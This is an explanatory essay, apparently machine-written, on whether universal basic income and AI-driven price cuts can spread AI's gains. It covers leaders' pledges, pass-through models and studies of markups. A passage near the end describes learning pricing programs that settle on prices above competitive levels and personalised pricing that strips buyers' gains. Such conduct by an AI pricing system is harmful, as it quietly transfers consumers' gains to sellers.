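# Can Universal Basic Income and Lower Prices Share Out the Gains from AI?

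## What AI company leaders have promised

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no test of means or work. The Basic Income Earth Network, an association of UBI researchers and supporters, uses nearly the same definition but specifies that the money goes to each person rather than each household. The idea is much older than modern artificial intelligence (AI), and the network dates from 1986. More recently, some of the people who build and finance AI have also advocated UBI. Knight (2026) quotes several of them in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, written for the network. They expect software and robots to take over much of the paid work that most people rely on for income.

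The same leaders say that most people can still end up better off, because goods and services will become much cheaper and because a universal income, or a share in the ownership of AI wealth, will support those whose work nobody needs any more. Both promises concern real income, which is what a person's income can buy at current prices. Someone who earns $40,000 a year gains as much when every price halves as when their income doubles.

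Nearly all of the leaders' statements are forecasts, such as "Prices will fall", or proposals for someone else to act, such as "The government should send cheques". Few are commitments, such as "We will contribute", which oblige the speaker to act and can cost them money.

### Forecasts of cheaper goods

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (16 March 2021) that people can come to afford a good life either by getting more money or because prices fall, and that falling prices make everyone wealthier. He reasoned that labour is the main cost at many stages of the supply chain, so machines that replace labour cut costs at those stages. In his example, robots build a house on land the buyer already owns, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on site. The house then costs little more than hiring the robots, which is also cheap if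 other robots made them.

The example assumes the buyer already owns the land, so it leaves out the part of a house's price that is hardest to reduce. Also, low costs lead to low prices only if nobody in the supply chain can charge more than cost, and Altman does not discuss this condition.

The title refers to Moore's law, the decades-long pattern of computer chips becoming twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman invited readers to imagine the cost of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. At that rate, $100 of shopping would cost about $3 after ten years and 10 cents after twenty. He wrote that technology can deliver this, but he gave no date, and quoting it as a prediction overstates what he wrote. He also noted that American housing, healthcare and higher education had become more expensive while televisions and computers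 became cheaper, and that redistribution alone would fail if those costs kept soaring.

By February 2025, Altman was more careful. In *Three Observations* (2025), he gave a rate only for AI itself, writing that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. As evidence he cited the price per token (the unit of text by which companies meter AI models), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He gave no rate for other prices, but predicted that the price of many goods would "eventually fall dramatically", while the prices of luxury goods and land might rise even more dramatically. AI is only one input to other goods and services, so how much its falling price affects the price of a haircut or a hospital stay depends on how much of that service AI can provide.

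Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested in OpenAI, has made the boldest dated predictions. In a March 2026 interview with Fortune, he said that AI would be capable of doing 80% of all jobs from about 2030, and that by 2040 an income of $30,000, or maybe even $10,000, would buy much more than $100,000 does today. For that to happen, prices would have to fall by at least 70%, or 90% on the lower figure. Over fourteen years, that is roughly 8% or 15% a year, and no modern economy has come close to either rate. Prices fall much faster in Altman's thought experiment, by 29% a year. Later in March, Khosla also told Fortune that the United States could develop a free AI doctor within two or three years and offer it to everyone on the planet.

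In an essay that Fortune (2026) discussed in July, Khosla warned that lower wages, lost jobs and deflation could just as easily deepen inequality as reduce it. He said the outcome depends on whether elected officials tackle the "severe redistribution problem pure capitalism may create". Fortune also pointed out that he and Elon Musk both have reason to talk up AI.

Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has repeatedly forecast abundance, but his forecasts about jobs have changed. He spoke of a "universal high income" when he met the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in November 2023 (Fortune, 2023). At the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024, he said that "in a benign scenario probably none of us will have a job", and that there would be universal high income and no shortage of goods or services (Fortune, 2024). *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala,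 2026) reports that after an AI event at the White House in September 2026, he still thought abundance the most likely outcome but said that jobs would evolve rather than disappear. On 3 December 2026 he told Tesla's shareholders that AI and robots could bring about a universal high income, according to the Chinese portal Sina (2026). If jobs evolve rather than disappear, far fewer people will need a replacement for their wages.

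In a January remark in Fortune (2026), Musk also guessed that money will "stop being relevant" far enough in the future. Altman disagreed in an August 2026 reply to Musk, saying that money will still matter in ten years (IBTimes UK, *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia*, 2026).

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also talks about abundance but puts more emphasis on the transition to it. In June 2025 he expected an era of human flourishing to begin in 2030 (Burleigh, 2025, *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*). In February 2026 he told Fortune that "radical abundance" would follow a turbulent transition lasting about a decade. Asked about job cuts, he said that if engineers become three or four times more productive, his company would want to do three or four times as much (PC Gamer, *If engineers are becoming three or four times more productive*). This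 is a statement of intent, and his company has a long list of things to build. A firm whose customers want only a limited amount of its product would have less use for the extra hours.

### Proposals for governments

Altman's 2021 essay also proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund new shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of the land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an annual distribution, partly in dollars and partly in company shares. Altman started with $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, assumed both would double in a decade, and subtracted 15% because the tax would depress values. That gives a tax base of $136 trillion, which would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults.

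The $13,500 payment is below the poverty line for a person living alone in the United States, but Altman argued that it would buy far more by then because technology would have made things cheaper. It would be enough to live on comfortably only if prices fell as he hoped. Otherwise, it would supplement other income. Altman included shares in the proposal because he wanted every citizen to be an owner, and he has kept to that idea. In May 2026, Knight reports, he said that he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough and that people should own a stake in what AI produces.

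In a post on X in mid-April 2026, Musk wrote that a universal high income, paid through federal cheques, was "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI", and that it would not cause inflation because output would outgrow the money supply. The post had more than 32 million views within hours, according to The Washington Times (2026). It gave no amount or source of revenue, and readers have disagreed about who would get the money. The Washington Times took Musk to mean payments to Americans whom AI displaces, whereas Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) took him to be extending the idea of a cheque for everyone regardless of income. The two programmes would cost very different amounts. In Paris two years earlier, Musk had also not said what a universal high income could look like, as KRDO's *Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs* (2024) noted.

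Khosla wants to tax capital gains (the profit on selling assets such as shares) at the same rate as wages and use the revenue to exempt everyone who earns less than $100,000 from federal income tax, starting in 2030. He argued that AI will favour capital over labour, so a lower rate for capital no longer makes sense, and he estimated that the change would take 125 million people off the tax roll at no cost to the government. The exemption would not help people who have lost their taxable income, though Khosla has separately spoken in favour of a basic income.

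Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the most conditional proposal. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" and gives priority to slowing it. He wants governments to measure AI's effects on jobs properly and give employers tax incentives to keep staff. He also favours wage insurance, which pays people who must take a worse job the difference between their old and new salaries. He would turn to UBI only if AI displaced workers on a large scale and permanently lowered the demand for labour. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could then pay for it, he wrote. Unlike Altman in 2021, he relies on a growing tax base to make income support affordable, not on falling prices.

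Anthropic published a fuller version alongside the essay on 10 June 2026. Its Economic Policy Framework (2026) sets out three tiers of response based on the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measures | Place of basic income |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff, training grants | None |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, monthly relief for people who have exhausted it, rules to slow the pace of displacement | None |
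| Above any historical peak | Income replacement for a large share of the workforce, new taxes | One candidate among several |

Fortune reported in June 2026 that the American unemployment rate was 4.3%, compared with a peak of about 25% in the 1930s. Anthropic would therefore consider a basic income only if conditions were worse than in the Great Depression. Even for that case, the company wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It named UBI as one possibility, along with public investment funds, workers' stakes in AI firms and larger personal accounts, and listed possible sources of revenue, including a tax on AI use.

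Anthropic gives a decent reason for this order. If a wave of job losses is temporary, support tied to finding work helps people back into jobs. If the demand for labour never recovers, the same measures can do harm, because they tie income more closely to employment when a society might need to loosen that link. Nobody can tell at the start which kind of shock it is, and Anthropic expects to phase out some early measures if things go badly. The trigger is weak because people can keep their jobs while their pay shrinks, which would not change the unemployment rate. Anthropic acknowledges this and asks governments to watch wages and other signals too, but it sets no thresholds for them.

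### Commitments

AI company leaders have promised much less than they have proposed. In its announcement of the framework, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic committed $350 million: $200 million for a fund that will pay for trials and evaluations of public policies, and $150 million for early-career fellowships. Anthropic meant the money for research and training, so dividing it among the public is a little unfair, but split among the 250 million adults in Altman's proposal, it would come to a single payment of $1.40 each, compared with the $13,500 a year that his fund would pay.

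Anthropic also said it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share" and to help fund the measures it recommends. It named no amount or formula, so the promise would be hard to break. Amodei's essay mentions a narrower, firmer pledge to cover the rise in electricity rates that AI data centres cause. Outside the AI laboratories, Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, gave $3 million to income programmes in American cities. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) mentions this gift alongside other technology executives' supportive statements.

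*The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a petition on Action Network, says that the people who build AI call UBI necessary "and then do nothing to make it happen". "Nothing" is too strong, given Dorsey's gift and Anthropic's research fund. The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would also have applied to companies like his own, but they would pay nothing until a legislature passed it.

### Where a $30 saving can go

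To judge any of these promises one has to know what happens to a cost saving after a firm has made it. Take a service that sells for $110 and costs $100 to provide. The $100 is the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The markup is the ratio of the price to the marginal cost, here 1.10. Now the provider adopts AI and its cost drops to $70, with the bill for the AI included. This is a productivity gain: the same output at lower cost. (More output from the same inputs would count as well.)

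The $30 has to end up somewhere, and the possibilities are few. Buyers gain if the price falls. Workers gain if the firm raises their pay. The state gains if it collects more tax, which it can spend on services or pass on to people it supports. Whatever remains belongs to the owners. Write p for the new price, w for the extra pay per unit, t for the extra tax and π for the owners' profit. The price must cover everything, so

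p = 70 + w + t + π.

Before AI the profit was $10. Add up what each group has gained since then, and the letters cancel:

(110 − p) + w + t + (π − 10) = 110 − 70 − 10 = 30.

The total is $30 whatever the firm, its competitors and the government do. Only the division changes.

| What happens | New price | Buyers | Workers | State | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price falls by the whole saving | $80 | $30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
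| The price stays where it was | $110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| The price stays, and the state taxes the extra profit at 21% | $110 | 0 | 0 | $6.30 | $23.70 |
| The firm keeps its markup at 1.10 | $77 | $33 | 0 | 0 | −$3 |
| Everyone gets something | $95 | $15 | $5 | $3 | $7 |

In the constant-markup row, a firm that always adds 10% to its cost adds $7 to a cost of $70, so its owners earn less per unit than before and buyers gain more than the whole cost saving. The owners may still do well if the lower price brings in enough new customers, but the table doesn't show this because it covers only one unit.

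If the original $10 was just enough to keep the owners' money in the business, the extra $30 in the second row is rent, meaning income above what is needed to bring about a product or investment. Monopoly profit is rent, and so is most of the return to land. But if the owners spent heavily to install the AI, part of the $30 may be an ordinary return they need to recover that spending. The distinction matters because a government can in principle tax away rent without losing the product.

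"Owners" can also include the shareholders of the company that supplies the AI. Suppose that company sees how useful its AI is and raises its fee by $20 per unit. The provider's cost rises to $90, leaving it only $10 of the saving to share out. The other $20 goes to the AI supplier, and so mostly to its shareholders, unless it goes to the supplier's workers, taxes or a chip maker instead.

Whether the $30 was somebody's wage matters even more. If it was, that person has lost $30 until they find other work. If they soon find a job at the same pay, the country has the old service plus whatever they now produce, so it is richer. If they never do, the country produces no more than before, and the four groups are sharing out one person's former earnings. The same goes for the $15 trillion of American wages that Khosla expects to "mostly go away". He reasonably counts it as a cost that vanishes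 from prices, but it is also the income with which people now buy things. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) summarises the exchange in which the futurist Martin Ford argues that if jobs stop giving consumers purchasing power, something else will have to.

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers; the rest goes mainly to owners of capital. In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios for the economy, modest, substantial and extreme, in *What will our economic future look like?* In the extreme one the labour share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 while the economy grows to about a third larger than it would be without AI, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). If the economy without AI is 100, workers as a group earn about 60 either way (60% of 100 or 45% of 133), so the entire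 gain goes to capital, and many individual workers could still lose badly. Axios also reports that the actual American labour share hit a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, but this must be a different measure from the one that starts at 60%, so the two figures don't form a single series.

The leaders' promises correspond to different columns of the table. Forecasts of cheap goods assume that most of the $30 reaches buyers. Federal cheques require the state to collect a good part of it, and schemes for shared ownership leave it with the owners but make more people owners. If competition has pushed the price down to $80, the firm has no extra profit for the state to tax, and the money for the cheques has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from a sales tax that puts the price back up. If the price stays at $110, the state has plenty to tax, but buyers save nothing. Altman ended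 his 2021 essay by promising both that everything necessary would be cheap and that everyone would have enough money to pay for it. That is possible with enough savings of this kind across the economy, but the savings would have to be split between lower prices and people's incomes.

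## When a firm that uses AI lowers its prices

Pass-through is the change in a firm's price as a fraction of the change in its cost. If the provider of the $110 service saves $30, pass-through is 1 if it cuts its price to $80 and 0 if it leaves the price alone. Most firms that adopt AI buy it from another company and sell something different, such as insurance or legal advice.

### How large the saving is

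AI lowers a firm's costs by the share of those costs it affects times the percentage it saves on that share. Suppose handling claims makes up 20% of an insurer's costs. If AI handles them for 40% less, including the cost of the AI, the insurer's total costs fall by 20% × 40% = 8%. Even if AI handled claims for free, total costs would fall by only 20%.

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a research review by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, cites 2025 estimates by economists at the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI could affect about 10% of American GDP in the short run and 15% over two decades. The economists assumed that AI would save about 25% of labour costs on that work at first and perhaps 40% later. Multiplying the share of GDP by the saving gives an overall saving of roughly 2.5%, rising to 6%. AI models have improved since, so these estimates are probably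 too low now. But Vinod Khosla's forecast that prices will fall by at least 70% would require far more. For example, AI would have to cut costs by seven-eighths across 80% of the economy, and firms would have to pass all of the savings on to customers.

### How competition divides it

Suppose buyers' demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units they buy at that price. Each unit costs $60 to make until AI cuts the cost to $40.

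A monopolist that sells 100 − P units at price P, with marginal cost c, earns a profit of (P − c)(100 − P), which is greatest when P is halfway between c and 100. At a cost of $60 it charges $80, sells 20 units and makes $400. At a cost of $40 it charges $70, sells 30 units and makes $900. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay, is Q²/2 when Q units are sold, so it rises from $200 to $450.

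The monopolist passes on half of the $20 saving out of self-interest. With costs at $40 a unit and the price still at $80, it makes $40 on each of 20 units. Cutting the price to $79 loses it $1 on each of those units but adds one more sale, on which it makes $39.

Under full competition, price equals marginal cost, so it falls from $60 to $40. Sales rise from 40 units to 60, and consumer surplus rises from $800 to $1,800. The firms make no profit before or after.

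Most markets lie somewhere in between. A standard model, due to the nineteenth-century economist Cournot, has n equal firms that each decide how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. With this demand, each firm's best output equals its margin, 100 − Q − c. Adding up all n firms gives Q = n(100 − Q − c), which rearranges to

P = (100 + nc)/(n + 1).

When c falls by $1, the price falls by n/(n + 1) of a dollar.

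| Equal firms | Price before | Price after | Pass-through | Buyers gain | Owners gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $70 | 1/2 | $250 | $500 |
| 2 | $73.33 | $60 | 2/3 | $444 | $444 |
| 4 | $68 | $52 | 4/5 | $640 | $320 |
| 9 | $64 | $46 | 9/10 | $810 | $180 |
| Full competition | $60 | $40 | 1 | $1,000 | $0 |

Four sellers are enough for buyers to get 80% of the cost cut as a lower price, and two-thirds of the total gain. Buyers do much worse with a single seller, however good the technology gets. If AI cut the marginal cost to zero, the monopolist would still charge $50. The losses also compound along a supply chain. If a monopoly supplier passes on half of its saving to a monopoly retailer, which passes on half of that, shoppers get only a quarter of the original saving.

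The formula assumes that every firm gets the saving at once. If only one of the four firms adopts AI, the price falls by only a fifth of that firm's saving, from $68 to $64. The firm's profit rises from $64 to $576, while each rival's drops to $16. Once the other three adopt too, the price falls to $52 and each firm makes $144. Buyers get most of their gain when the rivals catch up, and the first firm then loses three-quarters of its profit. Rivals can catch up quickly if they can all rent the same AI model, but not if the advantage comes from data or software that only the first firm has.

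The effect on prices also depends on which costs fall. Marginal cost is the only cost in the price formula, so a firm that uses AI to shrink its accounts department, whose cost hardly depends on sales, has no immediate reason to charge less. Buyers gain from such a saving only if it draws in new competitors. At a marginal cost of $60, this market has room for three firms if each must cover $100 of fixed cost, and the price is $70. If AI cuts the fixed cost to $25, there is room for seven firms, and the added competition lowers the price to $65.

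### Other demand curves, other answers

The n/(n + 1) rule holds for a straight demand curve and a constant marginal cost. Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, worked out what happens in general. For a monopolist with constant marginal cost, pass-through depends on how the demand curve bends:

- On a straight line it is one half.
- On an exponential curve, where each extra dollar on the price always loses the same percentage of sales, it is 1.
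- On a curve with constant elasticity, where each 1% on the price always loses the same percentage of sales, it is above 1, because the seller's best price is a fixed multiple of its cost.

The last case is the constant-markup firm that cut its price from $110 to $77 after its costs fell by $30. If a 1% price rise always lost a seller 2% of its sales, its most profitable price would be double its cost, so a $20 saving would lower the price by $40.

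Weyl and Fabinger suggest guessing the curvature of demand, which a price list doesn't show, from how much buyers differ in what they would pay. Niche products that a few people value far more than everyone else tend to have high pass-through. Products that save every user about the same amount of money tend to have low pass-through, because a price cut attracts almost no new buyers. Much business software is probably of this second kind.

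A monopolist still gains from a small cost cut when it passes much of the saving on to buyers. Its profit rises by the full saving on every unit it already sells, because the extra sales make up for the lower price. Buyers gain too, and the ratio of their gain to the monopolist's is the pass-through rate. In the example above, buyers gain $250 and the monopolist gains $500.

Even when many small firms compete, a cost cut mostly raises their earnings if they can't easily expand, for instance because they lack sites or licensed staff. When demand and supply respond equally strongly to price, a competitive industry passes on only half of a cost cut. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, corrected some of the 2013 paper's results on outside supply entering a market and on price discrimination, but not the pass-through rates given here.

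### What prices have done

The best-known evidence that buyers get most of the gain in the end comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In 2004 he estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations to society from 1948 to 2001. They captured about 7% at first, and that profit then shrank by about a fifth each year. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the work to major industries and reached the same conclusion. The pattern resembles the four-firm example, in which rivals wear away a profitable lead. But the 2.2% is an average over half a century, so a few firms or industries could have kept far more. We can also learn little from it about how long buyers wait.

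Studies of particular industries find that firms pass on part of a change in their costs. *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing* (Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker, 2020) found that manufacturers passed on about 70% of changes in their energy-related costs in the short to medium run. Energy prices affect every firm in an industry at about the same time, while savings from AI arrive unevenly, so early pass-through could well be lower. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, cites research finding that industrial robots, an earlier form of automation, raised productivity and lowered output prices.

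Several studies from 2026 look for the same effect from AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, used US Bureau of Economic Analysis accounts for 61 private industries. They compared the quarter of industries that used AI most, according to a Census survey, with the rest, before and after the start of 2022. In 2022 and 2023, output prices rose by about 2.3% a year in the AI-intensive group and 5.6% in the others. After allowing for each industry's earlier pattern, they estimated the difference at about 2% a year. The result held when they compared the early adopters of 2018 with the rest instead.

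They don't claim that AI caused the gap, and most of it probably has other causes. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and energy and food prices jumped that year, which hurt farms and factories more than software companies. Still, the gap is in the direction AI would be expected to produce. Costs in the AI-intensive industries also shifted away from labour and towards capital and materials, though this showed up only in year-to-year changes, not in levels. If that shift holds up, buyers and owners may both be gaining while workers' share shrinks.

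Larry Swedroe, who writes about investing on Substack, summarises a study that found producer price inflation was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower on average when the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. The effect was strongest in services. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) finds the same pattern for productivity in general, with producer prices rising more slowly in industries where productivity grew unusually fast than in other industries.

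Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition* describes a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Prices in industries with high and low exposure to AI moved together before the pandemic and diverged from about 2021. Generative AI came too late to have started the divergence, and supply-chain shocks explain part of it. The study's evidence on competition is more persuasive, and competition matters because savings on fixed costs reach buyers through new firms. By 2025 the growth of new businesses in exposed sectors was about 9 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend, and the increase included companies with payrolls as well as freelancers.

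This evidence is early. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on overall productivity was still small. A price effect of 2% a year would be surprisingly large by comparison.

Buyers can also gain without paying less. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a large Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software its sellers use. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adopters raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly because orders rose by 47.0%. These figures imply that revenue per order rose by about 3%, even though staff spent less time on each order. Customers may have bought more per order, so this doesn't prove that prices held steady, but there is no sign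 that the savings made orders much cheaper. Customers got better product information, faster-changing product lines and better service, and more sellers entered the categories where buyers had found it hardest to judge what they were getting.

#### Why cheaper expertise can raise a price

Prices have gone up at the largest American law firms. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that these firms' revenue grew 13% in 2025 while their billable hours hardly changed. Demand grew faster at cheaper firms. All three economists work for micro1, an AI company that publishes some of the legal benchmarks they cite, though their figures on courts and law firms come from elsewhere.

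Their explanation is that AI makes cheaper firms good enough for routine work, so price-sensitive clients move that work to them. The expensive firm keeps work whose clients care less about price, including high-stakes matters on which clients often forbid AI. In a simplified version of their model, the most profitable markup in dollars is 1 divided by the average share of work the firm loses for each extra dollar it charges. Suppose a $1 rise in the hourly rate drives away 1% of routine work and 0.2% of high-stakes work. If the firm does equal amounts of each, it loses 0.6% on average, and its most profitable markup is $167 an hour. If routine work shrinks to a quarter of the total, the average loss is 0.4%, and the most profitable markup is $250 an hour.

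People who don't hire a lawyer can still benefit from AI. The share of non-prisoner federal civil cases with a self-represented party reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, after nearly two decades between 9.5% and 12.1%. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts and estimated a relative rise of 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after adjusting for an earlier trend. These figures don't measure whether those people won as often as they would have with a lawyer. Much of the shift towards cheaper firms began before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it.

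Software companies have raised prices more openly. Fortune reported in May 2026 that they had used new AI features to justify steep increases in subscription prices, with Microsoft 365 as an example. Customers who wanted the features may think the higher price is fair, but the rest are paying more for the same product.

### Markups and market leaders

The most detailed study of AI and competition is a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026). It combines industry data with a model of the economy. The August 2026 version is marked "Incomplete draft", so the numbers may change.

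They couldn't observe AI use directly, so they measured the share of American online job postings that asked for AI skills, which rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to 2.56% in 2025. They then asked whether industries where this share grew faster also became more concentrated, with their largest firms taking more of the sales, and whether markups rose there.

| For an industry whose AI job share rose by one standard deviation more | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
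|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | about 8 points higher | no clear difference |
| Concentration index (Herfindahl–Hirschman) | about 30% higher | no clear difference |
| Average markup | about 5% higher | about 4% higher |

The estimates are correlations from fewer than 90 industries in each period. The sales data cover only publicly listed companies, which leaves out most of the small firms that might take business from the leaders. The markup measure divides sales by the cost of goods sold, so if a firm replaces production workers with software that its accountants record under overheads, its measured markup rises even if its price hasn't risen relative to its true costs.

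In the model, firms differ in productivity and each must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, so large firms adopt first. Larger firms also have less price-sensitive customers and charge higher markups. When AI improves or gets cheaper, firms that already use it become more efficient and take sales from other firms. Adoption also becomes profitable for some smaller firms, which win sales back. The first effect is stronger when few firms use AI, so concentration rises. Once more than about 15% of firms use it, the second is stronger and concentration falls.

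Firooz and colleagues use a Census survey to put current American AI adoption at about 18%, and infer that concentration should fall from here. That inference is fragile, because their calibrated model reproduces an adoption rate of only 15.2%, which is right at the peak of the curve. They also cite surveys of executives and organisations in which 70% or more of firms use AI, so the economy's place on the curve depends heavily on what counts as use.

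Markups, by contrast, depend in the model on why firms adopt AI. If firms adopt it because it gets better or cheaper, the average markup keeps rising, as firms that use it keep part of what they save on costs. If they adopt it because it gets easier to adopt, for example through simpler installation or training, the average markup rises at first and then falls as smaller firms with lower markups gain market share. Since markups rose with AI use in both periods, the three economists conclude that firms have adopted AI mainly because it got better and cheaper.

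A rising markup is evidence against the strongest forecasts of cheap goods, but it doesn't mean that prices rose. In the worked example, the monopolist's markup rises from 1.33 to 1.75 while its price falls by $10. If a firm's cost falls by 10% and its markup rises by 4%, its price falls by 6.4%. The evidence is consistent with firms passing part of the saving on to buyers.

The model also suggests that taxing firms for using AI would be a mistake. Big firms with market power produce too little, so welfare is highest with a subsidy of about 3% of AI users' revenue. The gain is worth 0.35% of consumption. But the model has a single representative household that owns every firm and collects all the profits, so it can't be used to separate gains to shareholders from gains to customers. That difference matters a good deal to people who own no shares.

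### When AI sets the price

AI changes what things cost to make, but firms also use it to set prices, which could take back some of what buyers gain. Firooz and colleagues cite 2026 research by Adams and others, which found that large firms are more likely to adopt AI pricing and that adopters, especially large ones, grow faster and have higher markups. This too is a correlation, and successful firms may be more likely to buy such software.

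Pricing software has harmless uses, such as helping firms change their prices sooner. Firms don't change their prices every day, and Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, includes this delay among the things AI could change. Faster repricing would pass cost cuts on to customers sooner, but it would also pass on cost increases sooner.

Competing pricing programs may learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. In a common method called Q-learning, a program tries out prices, records how much profit follows each one in each situation, and gradually favours those that have earned the most. If undercutting a rival regularly triggers a price cut in return, two such programs can settle at prices above the competitive level. Calvano and others showed in 2020 that this happens in simulations. Other economists dispute whether the result counts as collusion.

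*When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, 2026) used the same kind of program to test pass-through directly. Two simulated sellers learned to set prices, and then their costs fell by 30%. When both could reprice at once with up-to-date information, they passed on 56% and 44% of the saving on average. The simulation's demand equations imply that two sellers who each chose the best price against the other's would pass on about 94%. Buyers did worse than under that kind of competition in all 16 versions of the experiment. The simulation is small, the programs could choose only from widely spaced prices, and many were still changing their prices at the end. It shows that learned pricing can keep part of a saving from reaching buyers, but it contains no data from real companies.

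In the worked example with two competing firms, the cost cut from $60 to $40 raises consumer surplus by $444. If both firms also install software that learns to charge the monopoly price of $70, consumer surplus rises by only $94, so buyers lose nearly four-fifths of the $444 gain.

Personalised pricing, which bases each customer's price on an estimate of what they would pay, can take back more. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission described pricing tools that use details such as a shopper's location and browsing history. The monopolist with a cost of $40, for example, could sort its buyers more and more finely by how much they would pay.

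| What the monopolist can tell | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so everyone pays $70 | $450 | $900 |
| Who would pay at least $70 | $563 | $1,125 |
| Which of four bands a buyer is in (divided at $55, $70 and $85) | $366 | $1,406 |
| Exactly what each buyer would pay | $0 | $1,800 |

Buyers as a group benefit when the firm knows a little about what each of them would pay. With two price bands, it still charges $70 to those who would pay it and offers the rest a price of $55, so 15 more people buy. With four bands, it charges $85 to the customers willing to pay the most, and buyers as a group end up worse off than with one price. With perfect information, buyers gain nothing, compared with $200 before the firm adopted AI, even though AI has cut its costs by a third.

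Competition is again the main protection. If several firms sell the same product and each can supply it for $40, none can charge a keen customer $85 for long, because a rival with the same data will offer $84. Competition works less well where customers are loyal or switching is a nuisance.

Buyers may get AI of their own. The Wharton economist Jeremy Siegel argues that personal agents that hunt for deals and negotiate contracts could become "an important competitive, and disinflationary, force" (Pringle 2026, *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*). An agent that checks every seller in seconds would remove much of the buyer inertia on which high margins depend. But in the theoretical model of *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), sellers adjust their prices once a shopping agent finds more products and chooses among them without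 distortion. If prices on the platform fall, no consumer loses. In some markets, sellers raise prices instead, and buyers as a group end up worse off than without the agent.

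## Competition among the companies that sell AI

An AI supplier can raise its fee to take much of the saving from the firms that use its AI, as in the earlier example of the $110 service, but only if those firms have no better alternative. The same is true of the companies that sell chips and computing power to AI developers.

### The price of a given level of AI

Sam Altman's 2025 estimate that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year may have been a little low. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) note in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that a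 $50,000 car would sell for $296 after two years at that rate.

Prices fall much faster on some tests than on others. In January 2025 an OpenAI model scored 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). At the average rate, the price would have fallen less than 50-fold. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* was very roughly five- to tenfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and performance level.

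Prices per token, which Altman used as his evidence, can be misleading. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025, and another needed about 5 million to do the same in December. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost roughly three times as much in December.

All these figures apply to a buyer who wants the same performance as before. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Epoch AI did not measure the average price of AI. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 a month on a model. A year later, it could get the same work done for about $77 a month. But if the newest model costs as much per task as the old one once did, and the firm switches to it and doubles its number of tasks, its monthly bill would be $2,000.

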